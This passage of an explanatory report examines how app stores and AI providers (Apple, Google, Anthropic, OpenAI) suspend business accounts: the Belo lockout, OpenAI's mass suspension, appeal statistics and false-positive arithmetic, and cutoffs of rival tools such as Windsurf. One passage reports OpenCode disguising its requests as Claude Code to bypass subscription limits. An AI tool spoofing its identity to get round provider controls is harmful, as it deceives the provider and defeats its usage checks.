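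Critics reply that none of these numbers measures how often the stores are wrong. IBTimes UK points out that Apple has not published a false-positive rate. It also reports, but could not verify, a claim by a former head of App Store review that Apple increasingly blocks legitimate developers on mistaken suspicions of fraud. Pixel Envy sees the yearly fraud figures as an attempt to persuade developers and regulators that iPhone software should come only from Apple's store. The past totals it lists vary widely, falling from 428,000 terminations to 118,000 in a single year. The amount of fraud may not have changed nearly as much, so the totals probably depend heavily on what Apple chose to look for.

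### Epic Games kept one account and got another back

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, has challenged two terminations of this kind and won quickly both times. In August 2020 it deliberately broke Apple's rules by adding its own payment system to *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game the same day and told Epic it would close the company's developer accounts in two weeks. One of the accounts supported Unreal Engine, software that other studios use to build their own games.

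Epic asked a federal court in California for an emergency order. On 24 August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to make Apple bring back *Fortnite*, because Epic had caused that loss itself and could end it by following the rules. But she barred Apple from closing the Unreal Engine account. A separate Epic company held that account under its own contract, which it had not broken, and closing it could have harmed many studios that had no part in the dispute. That protection ended after the trial in 2021, when she ruled that Apple could, at its sole discretion, end its agreement with any company Epic controlled.

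Apple relied on that ruling in March 2024, when it closed the account of Epic's Swedish subsidiary weeks after approving it. Epic had wanted the account to open its own app store on European iPhones, and it published Apple's letter about the closure on 6 March. The European Commission asked Apple for an explanation, just as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to allow rival stores, was taking effect. On 8 March Apple agreed to restore the account, saying Epic had committed to following its rules. Epic had already given a similar assurance in February, before the closure, so the Commission's request probably mattered more.

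A small developer could use Epic's legal argument from 2020. Raya Games, for example, had its own contract and didn't control the former employee whose account caused the trouble. But Epic could pay lawyers to get the argument before a judge within days, and it could point to the harm to other studios. A firm with one puzzle game can do neither, and it would be very unlikely to get the European Commission to question Apple within two days of a closure.

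Publicity sometimes helps developers with large followings get their apps reinstated. Google removed the popular app Podcast Addict in 2020 and later reinstated it. One commenter quoted by The Register (2020) thought the app would have stayed banned if its developer hadn't had a large social media following. The makers of Pinreel, a video app that Google had also suspended, complained that Google's automated emails didn't explain what they needed to fix.

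Developers without a following have to rely on the stores' own procedures. Google accepts one appeal per enforcement action and answers only in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, according to ADR Center's *App removed from Google Play or developer account terminated*, so a developer in Poland or Brazil has to appeal in a foreign language. Since 28 January 2026, developers have also had to appeal an account termination within 180 days, according to Google's *Account termination appeal time limit*. Google says that nearly all successful appeals finish within six months anyway, and that the limit will help it answer the others faster.

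Developers with European users can go on to mediation, but only if Google agrees that the dispute is suitable, according to CEDR's *The Google Play Mediation Scheme*. EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body without Google's consent. In the first half of 2025, these bodies ruled on 11 disputes about Google Play. They sided with the complainant in six, but Google implemented none of those rulings. The median case took 86 days. Another ten disputes ended without a ruling, a category that includes settlements. Some of those complainants may have got what they wanted, because Google reviews each case again before the body rules.

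## Two companies shut out of Claude in April 2026

On Friday 17 April 2026, more than 60 people at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, simultaneously lost access to Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. The following Monday, the same thing happened at an agricultural technology company with 110 users. Both companies were several times the size of the letting agency, but neither seems to have had anyone to call at Anthropic.

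### Belo's 15 hours without Claude

Belo's app lets people receive money from abroad, exchange currencies and pay with a prepaid card. It has more than a million downloads on Google Play, according to Botcrawl's *Claude Suspends 60+ Belo Accounts*. Its staff had connected Claude to their other tools and taught it "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks. In a post quoted by Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026), Pato Molina, the chief technology officer, complained that they had lost the connections, the skills and their past conversations, or at least access to them.

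Molina published a screenshot of the email from Anthropic, which named no rule, user or conversation. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy, and that its team had reviewed the signals and confirmed the finding. Belo could appeal through a Google Form. Molina attacked the decision on X, and the post went viral. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, he later wrote that Anthropic had restored access: "Apparently, it was a false positive. And as always: Twitter is a service."

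The lockout lasted about 15 hours. Botcrawl reports that Belo had Google's Gemini as a backup. According to index.vn's *Argentine fintech Belo suffers disruption*, the company was also preparing to move to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, if Anthropic did not act quickly. A backup would have let staff carry on with new work, but without the skills and conversations they had built up in Claude.

Nobody has publicly explained why Anthropic reversed its decision. Index.vn reports a brief apology from the company, and Mein-MMO's *Startup relies completely on AI tool for daily work* mentions an internal review. But The FPS Review's *Anthropic Cuts Claude Access for a Company's 60 Employees* says Anthropic had not commented specifically on the case, so these details probably reached the press through Molina. An Anthropic employee replied in one of his threads on X, so someone at the company knew of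 the complaint. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) leaves open whether bad publicity caused the reversal, and an ordinary appeal might also have succeeded.

The email's claim that staff reviewed the evidence makes the mistake harder to excuse. If it was accurate, people at Anthropic confirmed a violation by a legitimate company, and Anthropic withdrew that finding within a day. The reviewers may have seen only fragments, without knowing who the customer was. Staff at a payments company have good reason to ask about stolen cards and money laundering, and such questions could look like fraud out of context. This explanation is a guess, since neither side has said what the signals were.

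### The agricultural company's unanswered appeal

The second case comes from *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme, 2026), a post on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News. The author, an employee of the unnamed company, first suspected that the suspension email was phishing. Because it was addressed only to the employee and had a link for a personal appeal, the employee next thought the ban was individual and tried to remember what could have caused it. Then colleagues compared notes on Slack and found that Anthropic had suspended everyone, including the administrators.

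The company submitted the form, tried several other channels and sent a direct message to the Anthropic employee who had replied to Molina. A day and a half after the suspension, it had heard nothing. alpinisme wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered an alert, since both have military as well as agricultural uses. The post gave the number of users as about 70, which the author corrected to 110 the same evening.

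The company also had an API account, which it paid for separately but managed through the same administrators. Its API keys (the passwords its software uses to reach the model) still worked after the suspension, and a renewal bill for that account arrived. No administrator could check the bill or the usage behind it, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. Since the API still worked, a later report by index.vn overstates the problem when it describes the company as paying for a service it could not use.

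Index.vn also reported that Anthropic had not responded before publication. Neither side seems to have commented publicly since, so it is unclear whether or when the company got its accounts back. Everything known about the case comes from one pseudonymous employee, who may not have known what 109 colleagues were doing with Claude.

### The four questions

| | Belo | Agricultural company |
|---|---|---|
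| Warning before access ended | None, by Molina's account | None, even for administrators, by alpinisme's account |
| Specific reason | None in the email Molina published | None, by alpinisme's account |
| Review by someone able to reverse the decision | Yes, within about 15 hours, though Anthropic wrote that an earlier staff review had confirmed the ban | No reply after a day and a half, by alpinisme's account |
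| What the business recovered | Access; no report of compensation | Nothing by 21 April |

Anthropic's email to Belo is the only evidence in either case that Anthropic itself wrote. The OECD incident database entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classes the Belo suspension as a malfunction, but an AI system generated the entry, so it is not independent confirmation.

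Belo's lockout was unaccountable despite the quick reversal, because Anthropic apparently never told the company what had gone wrong. Without a reason, Belo can't tell whether the same work will lead to another lockout. The agricultural company's lockout failed on every count at the time of the post. Its employee played down the damage, writing that the company also used other AI tools and that Claude was not essential. But under the assumptions used for the letting agency, the lockout would have cost the company $3,300 a day, more than its monthly bill of $2,750.

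### Going public as a way to appeal

Anthropic sent both companies to a Google Form, but far more people heard about Belo. Molina complained under his own name, as an executive of a well-known app, and news sites in several countries covered the story. An hour after it appeared, alpinisme's Hacker News post had eight points, the site's measure of readers' votes. Raw Signal's *A Reddit post claims Anthropic suspended an entire organization without warning* shows that the story also reached Reddit, still without the company's name. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the agricultural company may really have broken a rule.

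Other customers have had quick results after going public. According to *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator access to Claude*, Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent program OpenClaw, lost his account over "suspicious" activity and got it back within hours, after his post on X had spread. In another case that drew attention on social media, an Anthropic representative blamed an automated classifier for the ban, and the company offered the user a job opportunity, according to Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses*. But Anthropic suspended kashunstva, a hobbyist programmer without an audience, in May 2025 and did not answer several forms sent over the following months, according to *Anthropic account suspended, anyone reinstated?*

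These stories are not a fair sample, since customers who succeed through the appeals form seldom write about it, and some ordinary appeals do succeed, according to Anthropic's figures. Still, it is plausible that publicity works better, because a public post reaches employees outside the appeals queue and lets them see at once that the customer is a real business. Any of them could look up Belo and confirm that Molina worked there.

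However, a company that goes public also reveals that its provider has accused it of misconduct, and a business that handles other people's money may not want its customers to know that. The agricultural company's employee avoided this by staying anonymous, but that made it harder for a sympathetic reader at Anthropic to find the company's account.

### How a suspension spreads to everyone

Suspending a whole organisation multiplies the effect of each false positive. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one user in a thousand each year, and one flag closes the whole workspace. The letting agency, with nine users, would have a 0.9% chance of a mistaken lockout in a year. A company with 110 users would have about a 10% chance, although the detector is just as accurate for both. Anthropic probably waits for more than one flag, given the "high volume" in Belo's email. But if it counts signals across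 a company without allowing for the number of users, a large company will still reach the threshold for suspension sooner than a small one doing the same kind of work.

Alpinisme worried that a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could cut off everyone else. A commenter on the post suggested that someone could deliberately ask Claude forbidden questions until Anthropic banned the company. Nobody has shown that this happened in either case, but Amazon sellers have framed rivals in much the same way.

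Providers also have good reasons to suspend a whole organisation. A gang could buy a team plan with ten seats and, if the provider blocked one, carry on using the other nine. If a criminal has stolen an administrator's login, a warning to the administrator will reach the criminal. A provider is therefore right to close the workspace when the company is a front or an attacker controls it. It can rule out both possibilities more easily for an established business with its own email domain and a history of payments.

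The way Anthropic stores accounts may be part of the explanation. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a programmer working alone describes an error message about a "disabled organization". If Anthropic records every customer, even a single person, as an organisation, disabling the organisation may be its standard way to ban anybody.

An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Account Ban Appeal* form has fields for one name, one account email and a message, but none for a company or the number of people affected. If all 110 employees had submitted it separately, a reviewer might have seen 110 unrelated appeals. OpenAI asks for an organisation's ID as well as the user's, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*.

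Banning the administrators locked out the people best placed to find out which employee had caused the alarm, or whether someone had stolen a login. The company was lucky that its API keys still worked, since any software that depended on them could keep running. But a thief using those keys could also have continued, and no administrator could have logged in to cancel them. Anthropic already recognises a "primary owner" for company accounts, who handles employees' requests to delete their accounts. It could send suspension notices to the same person.

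### Narrower ways to stop misuse

Employees on a team plan log in separately, so Anthropic should be able to tell whose conversations were flagged. That is harder with an API account, where every request comes from the customer's software. Some providers let the customer attach a scrambled ID for each of its users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company sends these IDs, OpenAI may suspend only the user it suspects of misusing its cybersecurity models, after warnings and human review. If the company doesn't send them, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the entire organisation.

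Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also recommends such IDs, because they help Anthropic pinpoint violations. It advises business customers to "warn, throttle, or suspend" users who repeatedly break the rules, a gentler approach than the one Belo says Anthropic took with it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* also describes a slower process for organisations. If a company's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, the company gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. For a suspicious individual, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or block that person's ID. Wrongly blocking an ID harms fewer people than wrongly cutting off a company, but it is harder to undo because OpenAI cannot currently unblock IDs.

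These are OpenAI's written rules, and in practice a provider may not act in stages. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a Google customer who had used OpenClaw says Google froze their company's entire cloud account without first limiting the API or a single project. The freeze had lasted six days when the customer wrote about it.

A provider could apply the same idea to a team plan in five steps:

1. Refuse or delay the suspicious requests and let other work continue.
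2. Suspend the user who sent them, and tell the account's owner which rule and which activity are at issue.
3. Give the owner a fixed time to investigate and reply, such as the 72 hours that Amazon gives some sellers.
4. Suspend the workspace if the misuse spreads or the owner does not answer, but let one administrator log in to see bills, cancel API keys, copy out data and appeal.
5. Terminate the account only after a person has considered the owner's reply.

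An attack in progress would justify going straight to the fourth step. Anthropic's Usage Policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, already allows the milder steps of throttling an account or blocking individual answers. The cost of review is a more likely obstacle. The two hours of review would cost more than half of the letting agency's monthly payment, but only about 4% of the payment for 110 seats, so a provider that offered this treatment only where it paid for itself would leave out the smallest firms.

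### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic now has a separate procedure for organisations. According to its help article *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a person whose own account is in good standing can log in, see which of their organisations are "on hold" because of unusual activity, and click "Request a review" next to the organisation's name. In 2025 the same article sent people straight to an appeal form, and the part shown in Anthropic's search results did not mention organisations. The current version is undated, so it is unclear whether the change was a response to the April cases.

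The new procedure fixes the form's most obvious fault, because the request now identifies the company. It also distinguishes a paused organisation from a banned employee. But Anthropic sets no deadline for the review and warns that its replies are slower than normal. It doesn't promise to tell an administrator the reason or to keep the billing pages open. Banned users can export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they get depending on the violation. The more detailed export instructions cover only individual plans, so it's unclear what an employee on a team plan could save.

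Anthropic's explanations may have improved slightly. In June 2026, according to *None-US Claude users*, a user outside the United States received a suspension email that named a policy area, the rules on supported countries. The user still had to guess what had triggered the suspension, and asked Anthropic to give customers the category and date of the activity behind a ban.

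## Mistaken bans at OpenAI and the appeal figures from Anthropic

Belo and the agricultural company each had to persuade Anthropic to reconsider an individual decision. On Friday 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended many unrelated customers and noticed the mistake itself. Its staff later called this a "mass suspension event".

### The wrongful suspensions of June 2026

OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC, which was morning in America and afternoon in Europe. Its status page then said an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". By 16:09 it had restored those accounts and emailed their owners, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Another monitoring service's record, Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), runs until 06:16 the next morning, probably because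 OpenAI still had to repair subscriptions and credits. The affected services included several versions of Codex, so some programmers lost their main tool during the working day.

OpenAI suspended these people by mistake, so it gave them no warning. But it admitted the mistake within hours and restored access without waiting for appeals. It didn't publish the cause or the number of accounts affected, so customers can't tell whether something about their own use triggered the suspension. Without a stated cause, this was an unaccountable lockout, though a mild one for anyone who was back at work the same day.

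Appealing quickly may have hurt some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing immediately from the Baltics, before most Americans were awake, and getting what looked like an automatic refusal. Later that day, a message asked everyone to wait for a fix. According to Madbaron, accounts were then restored, but only for people who had not already appealed and been refused. OpenAI's support team wrote that it could not override or re-review a final decision, and that this was frustrating "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

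An OpenAI employee later gave a different account on the forum, writing that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron remembered the ban as "probably on Thursday", which fits this account, but also remembered the message arriving the same day, which contradicts it. If the employee is right, this was an ordinary disputed ban, and there is little other evidence that early appeals did any harm.

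Two more customers describe staying locked out after OpenAI had apparently cleared them. *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* describes how a doctoral student who researches language model security lost an account over suspected "Cyber Abuse". Hours later, OpenAI's safety staff wrote that they had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the account stayed closed, with prepaid API credits inside it. In *Account Deactivated*, a customer reports being told that the deactivation was an error and that access would return, but it never did. In another thread with the same title, an employee told a customer to submit a "reappeal", and the customer answered that the system would not allow one.

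OpenAI has a reason to make appeal decisions final, because a banned fraudster could otherwise appeal every day. But it needs an exception for bans it later finds it made by mistake. It could identify the accounts to restore by the error that led to their suspension, regardless of what had happened to their appeals.

In a smaller error on 25 June, OpenAI wrongly cancelled some subscriptions and took ten hours to fix them, according to its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

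### New complaints in October and November

From 12 October, people who used Codex for reverse engineering (working out how a program or device works) reported warnings and bans for "cyber abuse". One had been studying Samsung televisions. On 26 October an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that one security researcher waited 11 days before OpenAI apologised and restored the account.

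A larger wave of complaints began on 7 November. A subscriber to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, wrote on OpenAI's forum that OpenAI had closed the account that day without sending an email. The subscriber was in an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity work and logged in with a physical security key, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). Another Pro subscriber was told the account was linked to one OpenAI had already closed. The subscriber denied having any other account and appealed, but was refused about an hour later. A third, who had paid for about four years, reported that one appeal was refused within minutes and a second in about a minute, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). All these reports come from users, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared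 Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes them as unverified.

OpenAI's support account replied that it could not discuss individual accounts on a public forum and directed people to the appeal form. This policy protects customers' privacy, but OpenAI could still have described the bans in general terms. It does not seem to have done so since, or to have said how many accounts were affected.

机器之心 guesses that OpenAI banned accounts for reselling API credits, sharing seats, buying subscriptions in low-price countries or using its answers to train rival models. OpenAI had also begun to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card around 2 November. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) says software banned accounts in bulk with no individual review, but bases this on users' reports.

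If these guesses are right, many of the closures were justified. But a small firm can look a lot like a reseller. Suppose the letting agency's owner had bought nine individual subscriptions on the company card instead of a team plan, and two employees shared the front-desk computer. OpenAI would see many accounts, one card and one shared device, as it would with someone selling cheap access.

Some complaints on OpenAI's forum involve businesses. In *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a commenter whose employer paid for a Pro subscription lost it after about eight days and got no specific reason on appeal. Another commenter reports that a second account at the same email domain was closed immediately. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat describes losing an API organisation with unused prepaid credit without learning of a specific violation. The owner of a small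 script-writing bot received a refusal within seconds, according to *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*.

Refusals that fast are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, which says that appeals against termination "are reviewed by a human agent". The report also says that an automated system warns users as violations build up. Nobody can read a detailed appeal in a few seconds, though a person may have studied these cases before the ban and OpenAI may have seen no need to do so again. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* is vaguer and mentions only that "human oversight" supplements automated systems.

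### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The latest come from Anthropic (2026), a page it updated on 23 July. The earlier ones come from its February 2025 and August 2025 pages and an archived page for the second half of 2025. The figure of 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 is instead taken from *Public Data. Public Sources*, where the campaign site No AI Lockout repeats it.

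| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, and its reversals rose 25-fold. It reversed about one ban in 850 in late 2025 and one in 270 in the next six months. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them, but the totals don't show which.

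The appeal figures fit less well with the idea that nearly all the extra bans hit fake accounts created in bulk. The owners of such accounts rarely appeal, so the share of bans appealed should have fallen sharply, but it barely changed. Many of the extra bans therefore probably affected real people, unless appealing also became much easier. Those people may still have broken a rule, for example by using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and Anthropic doesn't separate such bans from bans for misuse.

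The number of appeals helps to explain the short answers. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day. At $60 an hour, spending two hours on each appeal, as assumed for the letting agency, would have cost $48 million over the six months, compared with $4 million for ten minutes each.

### Why nobody can read the number of mistakes from these totals

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so it made at least that many mistakes. Applying the 10.6% reversal rate on appeals to all its bans would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but people who appeal are not typical of everyone banned. Somebody with a thousand fake accounts will usually make more instead of defending the old ones, while a customer with two years of work in an account has a strong reason to appeal.

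The real number depends on how many wrongly banned customers appeal and how many of those appeals succeed:

mistaken bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned customers who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows either share, and the result depends heavily on both. The shares below are assumptions, except that the last row uses the overall appeal rate.

| Wrongly banned customers who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Mistaken bans | Share of all bans |
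|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The number of mistaken bans could be lower than 42,000, because Anthropic may have forgiven some people who did break a rule, as Apple does with some developers. One person may also send several appeals. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, classes 10% of its EU users' appeals as duplicates in *Appeals by Reporters*. If Anthropic counts each form separately, a persistent customer's chance of eventually succeeding is higher than 10.6%.

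Comparing overturn rates between companies doesn't answer the question either. Since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. Like Amazon's overturn rate, that figure includes both removed content and closed accounts, and a post is easier to judge than an account because the reviewer can see the whole post.

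### How a good detector bans so many innocent firms

Even when 99% of a provider's bans are correct, most of the businesses it bans can be innocent. For example, a provider might have 100 million legitimate accounts and 10 million abusive ones, most of them fakes. If it detects 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate ones, it bans 9.9 million abusers and 100,000 innocent customers, so only 1% of its bans are mistakes.

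Suppose that only one in 2,000 of the 500,000 established businesses among those accounts is abusive. The same detector bans about 250 abusive businesses and 500 legitimate ones, so two out of three banned businesses are innocent. The detector is as accurate for these businesses as for everyone else, but abuse is much rarer among them, so a larger share of the bans are mistakes.

Frequent checks add to the risk. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company checks conversations as they happen with several classifiers, which are versions of Claude trained or instructed to spot particular violations. If each of the letting agency's nine employees sent 50 messages a day for 250 working days, the agency would send 112,500 messages a year. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in a million would have about an 11% chance of flagging the agency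 at least once in that year.

False flags probably aren't random. If they were, a provider could almost eliminate mistaken bans by waiting for several flags before it banned anyone. But a security consultant whose normal work resembles an attack will set off the same classifier repeatedly. The "high volume of signals" that Anthropic cited to Belo could therefore have been one misunderstanding repeated many times.

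### What the providers publish and what is missing

Anthropic seems to be the only one of the three that publishes worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has worldwide figures for government data requests and reports of child sexual abuse material, but none for closed accounts. OpenAI's EU report for 2025 is more detailed in some respects, sorting measures by type of violation and by how OpenAI detected it, but it does not list the API among the services it covers. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so readers can't tell how many customers lost access.

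Google reports to the EU on its app store, search engine and other large services, but there seem to be no ban or appeal figures for Gemini. Google also gives no breakdown of outcomes for the 17.8 million complaints Google Search received in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA appeals*.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties for OpenAI by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Very large services already report the precision of their automated detection (the share of flagged items that break a rule), as Maynard describes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*. A precision figure for closed business accounts would be more useful to a small firm than any of the totals above.

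A provider could make its figures far more informative by publishing:

1. Bans, appeals and reversals for business accounts, with team plans and API customers shown separately, along with the number of users each ban affected.
2. The reason for each ban by broad category, such as fraud, cyber misuse, location, payment or a link to another account.
3. Whether software or a person made the original decision, and whether a person read the appeal.
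4. The median time to a decision, and the time within which the provider decided nine appeals in ten.
5. Why it reversed a ban: its own mistake, new evidence, or a second chance for someone who broke a rule.

Other companies already do some of this. X's *Global Transparency Report* breaks down suspensions by policy area and by whether software or a person acted. In one area, X suspended about 1.79 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and software handled all but 58,528 of them. An attacker can't learn from such totals which message triggered a detector, so the security argument against explaining individual bans barely applies to publishing them. Embarrassment may be the greater obstacle. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals attract criticism that Google avoids by publishing nothing similar about Gemini.

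Mistaken bans that nobody appealed would not appear in any of these figures. To estimate how many there are, a provider would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of all bans, whether or not they were appealed. If Anthropic examined 2,000 of its 11.4 million bans and found 40 mistakes, the true total would probably lie between 160,000 and 300,000, a narrower range than 42,000 to 1.2 million. At two hours per ban and $60 an hour, the work would cost $240,000. A second sample of the same size, drawn only from business accounts, would cost the same.

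## AI companies that cut off customers they compete with

A provider can also cut off a business it doesn't suspect of misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with some of the coding companies that buy their models, so each could gain by cutting those companies off. But a provider may also cut off a customer because it is short of computing power or is losing money on that customer, and outsiders have trouble telling which reason applies.

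### Windsurf loses its direct access to Claude

Windsurf made an AI coding tool that let users choose among several companies' models. In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Anthropic launched Claude 4 that month and gave direct access to competing tools such as Cursor and Devin but not to Windsurf, according to The American Bazaar. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was also ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that he had received less than five days' notice.

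In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It bought Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough for all its users. Free and trial users lost Claude immediately unless they supplied their own API key. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to shift some of the demand to that model.

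Anthropic explained within days why it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, confirmed at a conference that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned limited computing capacity and a preference for lasting partnerships. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep text generated by Claude away from OpenAI. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew.

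OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, partly because Microsoft, through its relationship with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license that technology and hire Mohan and several colleagues, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). On 14 July Cognition, the maker of Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company. Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said in a video quoted by VentureBeat, "We're friends with Anthropic again." By 16 July every paying user had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

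Windsurf had a warning and a public reason, but nobody has reported any review of the decision, and it recovered full access only after its prospects of joining OpenAI ended. The six weeks without full access did not ruin the company. Wang said it still had hundreds of thousands of daily users and that its revenue from large customers was doubling every quarter. Cognition, which renamed the product Devin Desktop in June 2026 (Noqta, 2026), has since reached a valuation of more than $26 billion (The Decoder, *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*, 2026). A ten-person company whose product worked with only one model would have had the same few days' notice, but no alternative such as Gemini to offer its users.

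### Why flat-price plans attracted outside tools

A Claude subscription cost $20 to $200 a month in early 2026, with limits on use but no charge per request. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it generated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

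Agents, programs that let a model carry out a long task by itself, use tokens quickly because they resend the task's history to the model at each step. Five hundred steps with a history of 100,000 tokens add up to 50 million tokens, or $150 for the input alone. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat wrote that a month with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. At that rate, two developers on $200 plans would pay $400 for work that would cost over $2,000 through the API.

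The Next Web gives a much higher figure for OpenClaw, $1,000 to $5,000 a day for one agent running around the clock. That can hardly be typical, because even at $1,000 a day, the 135,000 OpenClaw agents it counts would have used about $49 billion of computing a year at API prices, when Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $30 billion a year. But a small minority of such users could still cost Anthropic far more than they paid.

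OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, let its users use these cheap plans by making its requests look like they came from Claude Code. OpenCode and Clawdbot, a program later renamed OpenClaw, stopped connecting on 9 January 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the company had strengthened its defences against such imitation. He said that outside tools caused bugs Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. He also admitted that the change had automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic was reversing those bans.

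### Rule changes and bans without warning

The restrictions that followed differed a great deal in how much notice users had and what they lost.

| Provider and date | What changed | Notice | What affected users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 9 January 2026 | Subscriptions stopped working in OpenCode and similar tools | None | Use Claude Code or pay API prices |
| Google, February 2026 | Google blocked subscribers who had connected OpenClaw or OpenCode | None, by most users' accounts | Appeal, or wait for the general reinstatement on 27 February |
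| Anthropic, 4 April 2026 | Subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw | Less than a day after the public announcement | Pay by use, with a credit worth one month's subscription |
| Anthropic, planned for 15 June 2026 | Outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit | About a month | Carry on as before, since Anthropic paused the plan |

A rule change leaves the customer with a working account and a known price for continuing, as even Anthropic's abrupt April change did. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced it on X late on a Friday, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), and it took effect the next day. In an email to subscribers, Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that outside tools put on its systems, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI, said that he and an investor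 had tried to negotiate but won only a one-week delay. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features before locking it out.

The January block is harder to classify. According to Engineer's Codex, Anthropic's terms had forbidden such use since February 2024, but the company had not enforced them. After nearly two years, a customer could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic didn't mind. Anthropic's position became no clearer the month after the block. The Engineer's Codex article *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* reports that the company changed its documentation to ban the use of subscription logins in other products, then said that nothing was changing.

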